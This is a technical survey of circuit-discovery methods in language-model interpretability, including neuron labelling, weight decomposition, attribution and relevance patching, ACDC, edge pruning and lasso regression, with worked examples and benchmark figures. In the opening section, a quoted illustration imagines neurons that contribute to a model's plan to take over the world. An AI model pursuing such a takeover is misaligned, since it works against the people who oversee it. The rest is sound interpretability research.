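Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay went further and argued that most neurons are readable too. thezvi quotes his breakdown for Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".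 Another seemed to mix words containing "pr" with encoded web addresses, but when he decoded the addresses he found more "pr" words.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata also called the audit preliminary. Knowing what each neuron does separately would not reveal what neurons do in combination. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

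Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* takes the older view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. This matters more for reading the weights directly than for tracing a circuit on a single prompt, because a single prompt fixes the context, whereas a weight connects the same two neurons in every context.

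Selecting neurons by their main function can leave a circuit incomplete, because the behaviour under study may depend on a different function. Suppose that 95% of a neuron's strong activations fit its label, but the behaviour depends on the other 5%. Anyone who uses the label to decide whether the neuron belongs in the circuit will leave it out, even though the label is accurate. Many neurons may also lack a clear label. If Cammarata's sample from GPT-2 XL is representative, about 30% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or 92,000, do not have one main meaning. The agreement circuit in Llama needed only about 200 neurons, so the unexplained neurons could easily include important ones.

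### Training a model with fewer connections

Neurons and learned features both describe activations. We can instead look for parts in the weights, which determine what the model does with those activations. Gao and colleagues (2025) did this most directly, by training weight-sparse transformers from scratch with most weights set to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. These models have much smaller circuits than dense models with comparable loss, and people find the circuits easier to understand.

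Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model with comparable abilities, according to a figure cited in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The circuits found this way also explain the new sparse model rather than one that people already use.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses the individual weight as its unit of study. Most circuit research chooses a behaviour and then looks for the parts behind it, so it misses parts that belong to no known behaviour. Examining every weight avoids this problem, at least in a model sparse enough that individual weights can be interpreted.

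### Decomposing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and tries to split its weight matrices into meaningful pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues write a matrix *W* as

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece *c* reads one direction, *V<sub>c</sub>*, from the input and writes along another, *U<sub>c</sub>*. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces are important at once. It also requires the model to give nearly the same output when any combination of unimportant pieces is partly or wholly ablated. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

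This is stricter than the usual faithfulness test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. A circuit can pass the usual test while omitting two pieces that cancel each other out, but Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as important. The rule still allows omissions due to redundancy, because training favours keeping only one of two interchangeable pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token position used 205. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance, a level the original model reached after 8–12% of its training. Damaging combinations found by a short search changed the output moderately, but those found by a search eight times as long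 changed it drastically, raising the divergence from the original output from 0.83 to 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues note that perfect robustness to such searches may not be desirable, but the result shows that the pieces labelled unimportant can still have large effects together.

Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective. Part of this advantage came from the objective, since the pieces are trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce the output of each MLP. When the objectives were matched, the pieces were no longer better in every comparison, though they were less prone to overfitting to the training objective.

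The method has also been hard to scale. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used it to decompose one matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four examples that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance. It succeeded 62% of the time on pieces from their own method, which also overlapped much less in the tokens that activated them.

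Cao and colleagues improved the result by linking each piece of the weights to a learned feature of the activations, so that both switch on together. They also trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, instead of judging them partly by the final output many layers later. In GPT-2 small, the method found pieces inside the heads of the IOI circuit, which gives more detail than a list of heads. One piece in head 3.0 detects the duplicate name, another in head 5.5 performs induction, and both feed the S-inhibition mechanism in head 8.6. The method scales better, but it no longer trains directly for the property most relevant to completeness, which is that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests.

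### Sparse Weight Decomposition

In August 2026, Yan and colleagues proposed Sparse Weight Decomposition, a method that requires less computation. It approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices with many zero entries, *W ≈ AB*. Each unit is one column of *A* and the matching row of *B*, so it reads from a limited set of input coordinates and writes to a limited set of output coordinates. The method chooses the entries to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. A variant uses only the weights.

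For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a version of parameter decomposition needed about a million. When the replacements were equally accurate, its circuits needed far fewer connections on all four tasks, including IOI. Counting connections favours this method because its units are designed to have few of them. But Yan and colleagues report that it also needed fewer units, and they found a similar advantage for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

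Errors accumulate when the method replaces the whole model. After Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model with the same number of active weights had a loss of 3.45, but training it took 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. The drawback of fine-tuning is that the circuits now describe an adjusted copy rather than the original network.

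Yan and colleagues also measure how much of the behaviour a circuit retains relative to the replacement model, not the original. If the factorization loses part of the original computation, a circuit can still get a perfect score without that part. The factorization is also not unique, since its units can change with the text sample, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries. They therefore advise treating the circuits as explanations specific to a task and a procedure.

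## Scoring components by their effect on the output

Whether a circuit consists of heads, neurons or learned features, most discovery methods choose among them by scoring each one's effect on the target. The most direct score comes from patching. Let *a* be a component's activation on the clean prompt and *a′* its activation on the corrupted prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure the component's effect as the change in the target under noising, which replaces *a* with *a′*. Written as a drop, so that components which support the behaviour get positive values, this is

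$$\text{effect} = m(a) - m(a')$$

where *m(a′)* is the value of the target in a clean run with that one replacement.

Measuring each component's effect takes a separate forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), and a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure for every pair of prompts. This is practical for the heads of GPT-2 small but not for the neurons of a large model. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

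### Attribution patching

A gradient provides a much cheaper estimate. If the target changes roughly in a straight line between *a* and *a′*, we can work out the size of the change from the slope at *a*. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

and rearranging it gives the attribution score

$$m(a) - m(a') \approx (a - a')\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

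Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the clean values is (1.2, −0.4). The score is 1.5 × 1.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) = 2.0, so patching the head should lower the logit difference by about 2.

The method is faster because a single backward pass, working from the output towards the input, computes the gradient for every activation. Two forward passes supply all the values of *a* and *a′*. In *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the technique, Nanda estimates that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would be about 30,000 times faster this way than by exact patching.

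Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers would then check by other means. Kramár and colleagues do this by ranking components by their estimated effect and then actually patching them, starting at the top of the list. Overestimates do little harm because the exact test corrects them. An underestimate is more serious, since a component ranked too low may never be tested and will then be missing from the circuit.

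On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for most layers, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. The model also rescales the stream by its overall size before each layer uses it, and a linear estimate approximates this rescaling badly. The first MLP seems to act mainly as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. Nanda suggests that these embeddings are closer to a set of separate points than to a smooth range of values.

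### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. Each node reads the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. Corrupting the edge from node *u* to node *v* therefore changes the input of *v* by the difference in the output of *u*, and leaves what every other node reads from *u* alone. With *z<sub>u</sub>* and *z′<sub>u</sub>* as the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, the score is

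$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}$$

All edges into *v* share the gradient at the input of *v*, so one backward pass is still enough to score every edge. Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of this score and keep the highest-ranked ones.

On two of three tasks, this ranking was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. ACDC is an earlier algorithm that measures effects by actually patching edges. But the individual estimates were poor. On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that they were about twice as large as they should be.

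*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed that agreement with a manual circuit can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits remained completely unfaithful up to 1,000 edges, partly because they omitted the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. EAP scored this edge too low, and the circuit could not work without it.

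### Saturation and cancellation

The simplest way for a gradient to miss an important component is saturation. Suppose the target is *y* = min(1, *a*), and *a* is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one. Moving *a* from 0 to 3 raises *y* from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. But *y* stops rising once *a* reaches 1, so the slope at *a* = 3 is 0 and the attribution score is 3 × 0 = 0. The slope at *a* = 0 is 1, so using it instead would give a score of 3 × 1 = 3, three times the true effect.

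Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope over the whole path. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. In practice, researchers sample the slope at a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points ending at *a* = 3 would give a score of 0.6, and ten would give 0.9.

Attention saturates in a similar way. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the query hardly affects it, but a large change may shift the head's attention to another position. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked far too low. To correct this, they calculate the new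 attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure that occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by about 11% could then make the estimated total zero. In two of the worst underestimates they corrected, the direct effect was more than 5 times the total in one case and more than 12 times in the other.

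To disrupt the cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. They also take absolute values before averaging over prompts, because a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half could otherwise score zero. Since some components with real effects may still score low, they patch random groups of low-scoring components to statistically bound the size of any missed effects.

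Some targets make the gradient useless for every component. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. It is never negative and is zero for the unpatched model, so the unpatched model is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task-specific targets, such as the logit difference.

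### Integrating along an activation or along the input

Inside a network there are two natural paths for integrated gradients to follow. Marks and colleagues vary one component's activation from *a′* to *a* while the prompt stays the same. With *n* steps, the score is

$$(a - a')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{n}(a - a')}$$

With enough steps this equals the exact patching effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. But changing an early activation also changes the later ones, so one set of runs cannot cover the whole model. Marks and colleagues therefore go through it one sublayer at a time, and the computation grows with the model's depth. They save time by varying all the components in a sublayer together, but each score can then include part of the interactions between components.

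Hanna and colleagues vary the input instead. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted prompt *x′* and the clean prompt *x* in changing proportions and runs the model on each blend. The score of an edge is

$$(z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}\right|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}$$

Every activation in the model now changes at the same time, so the same runs can be used to score all the edges. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP, however many layers the model has. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the blended inputs give nonzero gradients.

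However, the scores no longer converge to the exact effects. Arora and colleagues point out that EAP-IG averages the gradient and then multiplies it by the activation's total change, which is a good approximation only if the activation changes at a steady rate. In the example of *y* = min(1, *a*), suppose *a* stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then climbs steadily to 3. Because *a* is below 1 for two-thirds of the path, the average gradient is 2/3 and the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, twice the true effect. Conductance, a related method, avoids this error by multiplying the gradient at each step by the activation's change over that step.

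Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. EAP-IG's top 50 or so edges also agreed more closely with the top of the exact ranking, though its overall ranking was no better than EAP's. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, with large gains on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. EAP-IG performed about as well as the slower method of Marks and colleagues. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs did nearly as well, and was clearly worse only on subject-verb agreement.

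Exact scores gave the best circuits on IOI but not on the word-category task. On IOI, their circuits reached a faithfulness above 0.8, whereas EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 when the target was the logit difference. On the word-category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and the circuits based on exact scores were less faithful. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have done so well because it missed important heads that work against the right answer. If so, the scoring error improved faithfulness by making the circuit less complete.

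### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. Relevance patching changes only the backward pass, replacing the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that explains a network's output by dividing it among the components of each earlier layer in turn. The method treats some quantities in this pass as constants, so that each nonlinear step becomes multiplication by a fixed number.

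The version of RelP that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 freezes three quantities. The first is the divisor in normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. The second is the gate in the MLP's activation function, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on each value *x* and multiplies it. The third is the set of attention weights in each attention head.

We can treat the saturated example the same way. At *a* = 3 the output is 1, which is *a* multiplied by 1/3. If we freeze the 1/3, the slope becomes 1/3, and a single backward pass gives a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct when the corrupted value is 0. But freezing can also introduce an error. If the corrupted value were 2, the output would be 1 on both prompts and the true effect would be 0, yet the score would be (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3.

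Many current models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two signals that both depend on the same input. Suppose the signals are 2 and 3, so the product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the output twice. The half rule divides the gradient through the product by two, which brings the total back to 6.

Arora and colleagues show that, with the half rule, RelP conserves the total score from layer to layer when the baseline is zero. Without it, the score would double each time a path passed through a gated MLP. Conservation does not guarantee that the right components get the credit, so researchers still need to compare the scores with exact patching.

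Jafari and colleagues did this on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlations of attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) with exact patching for four of those models, rounded to two decimal places.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
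| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP came closer to exact patching than plain attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains were greatest for MLP outputs, where attribution patching's estimates were sometimes almost unrelated to the true effects. Agreement with exact patching was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model is too few to show that RelP gets worse with size, but the high correlations in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

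These results also come from a version of RelP that did not freeze attention. Freezing the attention weights removes any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly in this way. A fully frozen score would miss this effect and could leave them out of the circuit, even though exact patching shows that they matter.

Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with ten steps of integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their circuits of about 200 neurons, and on the MIB benchmark it was among the best methods they compared.

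Papers that use RelP do not all compute the same score. Jafari and colleagues take the coefficients from the clean run, while Li and Subramani take them from the corrupted run, which corresponds to denoising. The frozen values differ between the two runs, so a component can get different scores from the same pair of prompts.

### Contextual decomposition

It is also possible to estimate a component's contribution without gradients. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split the component's activation into its mean over a reference set, which they call the irrelevant part *γ*, and its deviation from that mean, the relevant part *β*. They then carry the two parts forward through the model separately. A linear layer with weights *W* and constant *b* shares out the constant in proportion to the size of each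 part:

$$\beta_{\text{out}} = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\,b$$

The rest of the layer's output becomes the new irrelevant part. When the calculation reaches the model's output, *β* is the component's contribution to the target.

The two parts always add up to the model's real activation, and Hsu and colleagues describe the method as free of approximations. The scores still depend on the convention used to divide the output of a nonlinear step between the two parts. For example, when attention multiplies a query by a key, only the product of their relevant parts counts as relevant.

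Hsu and colleagues tested the method on circuits of attention heads for three tasks, including IOI. They measured how well its scores separated heads in the manual circuits from other heads. The average was 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search took seconds, about as long as EAP, whereas ACDC often took hours. The method was especially good at finding the negative and backup name movers, which the other algorithms tended to miss. This is partly because its score for one internal component's influence on another measures only the size of the influence, so a head that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. The manual circuits were still more faithful than automatically found circuits of the same size.

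### What a score for one component depends on

Better approximations bring a score closer to the exact patching effect, but that effect itself depends partly on the baseline. If *y* = min(1, *a*) and *a* is 3 on the clean prompt, the exact effect is 1 when the corrupted prompt sets *a* to 0, but 0 when it sets *a* to 1.5. The effect differs even though the clean value of *a* and the way the rest of the model uses *a* are the same in both cases.

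A component's score also depends on whether its effect is measured in logits or probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere. Suppose two patches each lower the logit difference by 1, one from 3.5 to 2.5 and the other from 0.5 to −0.5. Counting only the two candidate answers, the first patch lowers the probability of the right one by about 5 percentage points and the second by about 24. A cutoff based on probability could therefore keep one component and reject another with the same effect on the logits.

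Finally, a component's score measures the effect of changing it while everything else stays fixed. Let *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either one alone leaves *y* at 1, so each has an exact effect of 0, even though corrupting both reduces *y* to 0. Integrating along either activation alone also gives 0. Integrating along the input changes *a* and *b* together and gives each a score of 1/2, so the less exact method detects both components here.

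Something similar may happen with the backup name movers. Nanda found that attribution patching can flag a backup head as important even when exact patching shows little effect, because a linear approximation cannot capture how the model compensates for a change. But the estimate may have the wrong sign, so the score can point to a backup head without showing what it does.

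## Turning scores into a circuit: search, learned masks and regression

Choosing a circuit from a list of scores takes a selection rule, and different rules can produce different circuits from the same model. In the earlier example, the target is *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either component alone is enough to make *y* = 1, so a complete circuit has to contain both. Most common rules tend to keep only one, and some keep neither.

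| Rule | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* or threshold | One score per component | The highest-scoring components | Components that matter only in combination |
| Greedy backward search | The model, paired prompts and a cutoff | The edges whose removal did enough damage when tested | All but one of several interchangeable edges |
| Learned mask | The model, prompts and a size penalty | The edges whose gates stay open after training | Components that improve the match by less than they cost |
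| Sparse regression | Recorded activations | Links with nonzero coefficients | Components that duplicate a better predictor |
| Integer program | Signed edge scores and a size limit | The connected set of edges with the highest total score | Edges with low individual scores |

### Ranking by score

Top-*k* selection ranks the components by score and keeps the first *k*. A threshold rule keeps every component whose score exceeds a cutoff. Both treat the scores as independent, so neither can correct for effects that the scores miss. Exact patching gives *a* and *b* a score of 0 each, so the ranking drops both and the circuit fails. Integrating along the input gives each a score of 1/2, so the ranking keeps both if *k* is large enough.

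The circuit also depends on whether components are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. Suppose three components contribute 2.0, 0.6 and −1.5, for a total of 1.1, and we keep two. Ranking by signed score keeps the first two, and the circuit's output is 2.6. Ranking by absolute value keeps the first and third, and the output is 0.5. Signed ranking drops components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers, so the circuit can outperform the full model.

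The highest-scoring edges may not connect to each other. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a greedy algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards, adding the top-ranked edges that feed the components already chosen. It then deletes anything left unconnected. A high-scoring edge early in the model may therefore be added late, or not at all, if the edges that link it to the output have low scores.

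### Greedy backward search

ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tests each edge in a graph from which it has already removed others, so the scores aren't fixed in advance.

1. Start with the full graph *G* as the current circuit *H*, and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what each carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
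3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. If the increase is below a threshold *τ*, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move to the next node and repeat.

In symbols, edge *e* goes if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

In the example, ACDC tests *a* first, finds no change and removes it. Removing *b* would now reduce *y* from 1 to 0, so *b* stays. If ACDC tested *b* first, the circuit would contain *a* instead. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, and which one ACDC finds depends only on the order of testing. The published experiments tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones, and in one case the order changed the results. ACDC also never reverses a removal. Since the threshold applies to each edge separately, many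 small losses can add up to a large one.

The threshold affects which heads ACDC finds in the IOI circuit. At *τ* = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 Wang and colleagues identified by hand, but no negative name movers. At about 0.004, it kept 443 edges and recovered the negative name movers, along with several heads that the manual analysis had not included. When the search used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name movers. Removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit improves the logit difference, so the search removes it.

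On the task of completing a Python function's documentation, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges. The resulting circuit scored a wrong answer 1.7 logits above the right one on average, whereas the full model scored the right one higher by 0.48. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, and the right answer then scored higher by 0.58. The smaller circuit closely resembled the one that researchers had found by hand, which did almost as badly.

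### Learned masks

Testing edges one by one becomes impractical in large models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead optimise all the edges together. Their method, Edge Pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a gate *z* between 0 and 1. If *y<sub>j</sub>* and *ỹ<sub>j</sub>* are the outputs of component *j* in the circuit's run and on the corrupted prompt, then component *i* receives

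$$\sum_j \left[ z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j \right]$$

An edge with a gate of 1 carries the normal signal, and one with a gate of 0 carries the corrupted signal. A circuit needs gates that are exactly 0 or 1, but gradient descent needs values it can change gradually, so the method allows mixtures during training. It draws the gates from a distribution that often produces exactly 0 or 1, and rounds them at the end. The training loss is

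$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{circuit}) + \lambda_1(t - s) + \lambda_2(t - s)^2$$

where *s* is the fraction of edges removed so far and *t* is a target that rises during training. The first term favours keeping edges that affect the output, while the others push for a smaller circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues found that gates on edges alone had difficulty reaching very small sizes, so they added a gate for each node. Closing a node's gate removes all its outgoing edges at once.

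With 200 training examples and 96.6% of the edges removed, Edge Pruning's circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's and 3.47 for EAP's. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC more than five hours and EAP 21 seconds. With 100,000 examples, EAP took over three hours, longer than Edge Pruning, and its circuit was no better.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, on evaluating Boolean expressions. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges was 79% accurate, close to the model's 82%. But it gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the questions, even though each has just two possible answers, so the circuit and the model get somewhat different questions right.

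The starting values of the gates can determine which edges survive. Suppose we minimise (1 − *y*) + *λ*(*z<sub>a</sub>* + *z<sub>b</sub>*) in the example, where *λ* is a small penalty and *y* = min(1, *z<sub>a</sub>* + *z<sub>b</sub>*). Every pair of gate values that adds up to 1 is equally good. If the gates start at *z<sub>a</sub>* = 0.9 and *z<sub>b</sub>* = 0.6, the penalty lowers both at the same rate until they reach 0.65 and 0.35, and rounding keeps only *a*. If we swap the starting values, rounding keeps only *b*. Bhaskar and colleagues report that size and faithfulness were very consistent across random initialisations, but as this toy model shows, different edges can give the same size and faithfulness.

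*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Mondorf and colleagues that uses EAP-IG scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's gates. This speeds up convergence and lets training refine the scores. However, it could also carry over errors in the scores, because an edge with too low a score starts with its gate nearly closed.

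Because learning a mask is a form of training, it can find a subnetwork that fits the task even if the network never learned to use that subnetwork. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested for this by running the searches on networks with scrambled weights. All the methods reached much lower divergences on the trained networks. But subnetwork probing, an earlier method that learns masks, also made some progress on the scrambled ones, and the paper concludes that this method is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

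### DiscoGP and IBCircuit

Edge Pruning's closed gates still pass along corrupted activations, which contain everything the two prompts have in common. DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues) replaces those activations with zeros, so the selected edges have to do the task without that shared information. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this distinguishes a circuit from what DiscoGP calls a sheaf, a subgraph that can perform the task in isolation.

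DiscoGP gives each edge *e* a trainable number *l<sub>e</sub>*. A sigmoid function *σ* turns this number, plus random noise, into a value between 0 and 1. The forward pass rounds the value to 0 or 1, while the backward pass uses the unrounded value to obtain a gradient. Training therefore evaluates actual subgraphs and not mixtures. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\sigma(l_e) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$$

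Here *E* is the set of all edges. The first term rewards performance on the task, the second penalises size, and the third penalises a subgraph whose complement can still do the task. DiscoGP is unusual in making a form of completeness part of the search.

*IBCircuit*, by Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), dispenses with corrupted prompts during the search. It replaces a component's activation *h* with a mixture of the activation and random noise *ε*:

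$$\hat{h} = \lambda h + (1 - \lambda)\,\varepsilon$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation. Training adjusts the weights *λ* jointly to keep the output close to the model's while letting as little information as possible through the gates, a trade-off known as the information bottleneck. The method then applies a top-*k* rule, keeping the *k* components with the largest weights.

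IBCircuit recovered more of the published heads than ACDC and other baselines did on the IOI task, but fewer than ACDC did on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. When selecting edges, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Bian and colleagues count a larger logit difference as better, even if it exceeds the full model's, so part of this advantage could come from dropping components that oppose the right answer.

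### Regression on observed activations

All the methods so far change something inside the model or use gradients to estimate what a change would do. CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, only observes. It records the activations on many prompts and fits a linear regression that predicts each component from earlier ones. With the activations in a matrix *X* and the coefficients in a matrix *A*, it minimises

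$$\|X - A^{\top}X\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This kind of regression is called the lasso. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge, and the order of the layers determines its direction. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass.

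Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with planted circuits, so the right edges were known. They counted both missed and spurious edges as errors. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per network, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. A nonlinear version reduced the average to 2.84 errors but was slower than EAP-IG in most cases.

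Yin and colleagues say this matches the accuracy of existing methods with less computation. The error counts support that only roughly, because most of the planted circuits have just two to four edges. On the 16 synthetic networks, CircuitLasso found an average of 40% of the true edges and EAP-IG found 49%. On average, 71% of the edges CircuitLasso selected were correct, compared with 85% for EAP-IG. In two networks with two-edge circuits, CircuitLasso found neither edge while EAP-IG found one. For all three methods, most errors were missed edges.

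Speed matters more for learned features, since a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of them per layer. Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to find features that made a classifier guess people's professions partly from their gender. In Gemma-2-9B this took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method by Marks and colleagues that uses interventions. Accuracy after retraining was similar. The test used features from a single layer, so it provides little evidence on whether the links between layers are right.

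A correlation between two features doesn't imply that the model uses one to compute the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to sentences in which both ideas appear, such as "He said that himself was hungry". GPT-2 passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so a feature active at "hungry" cannot affect one active at "himself". The regression can't account for this order because CircuitLasso first averages each feature over the whole sentence.

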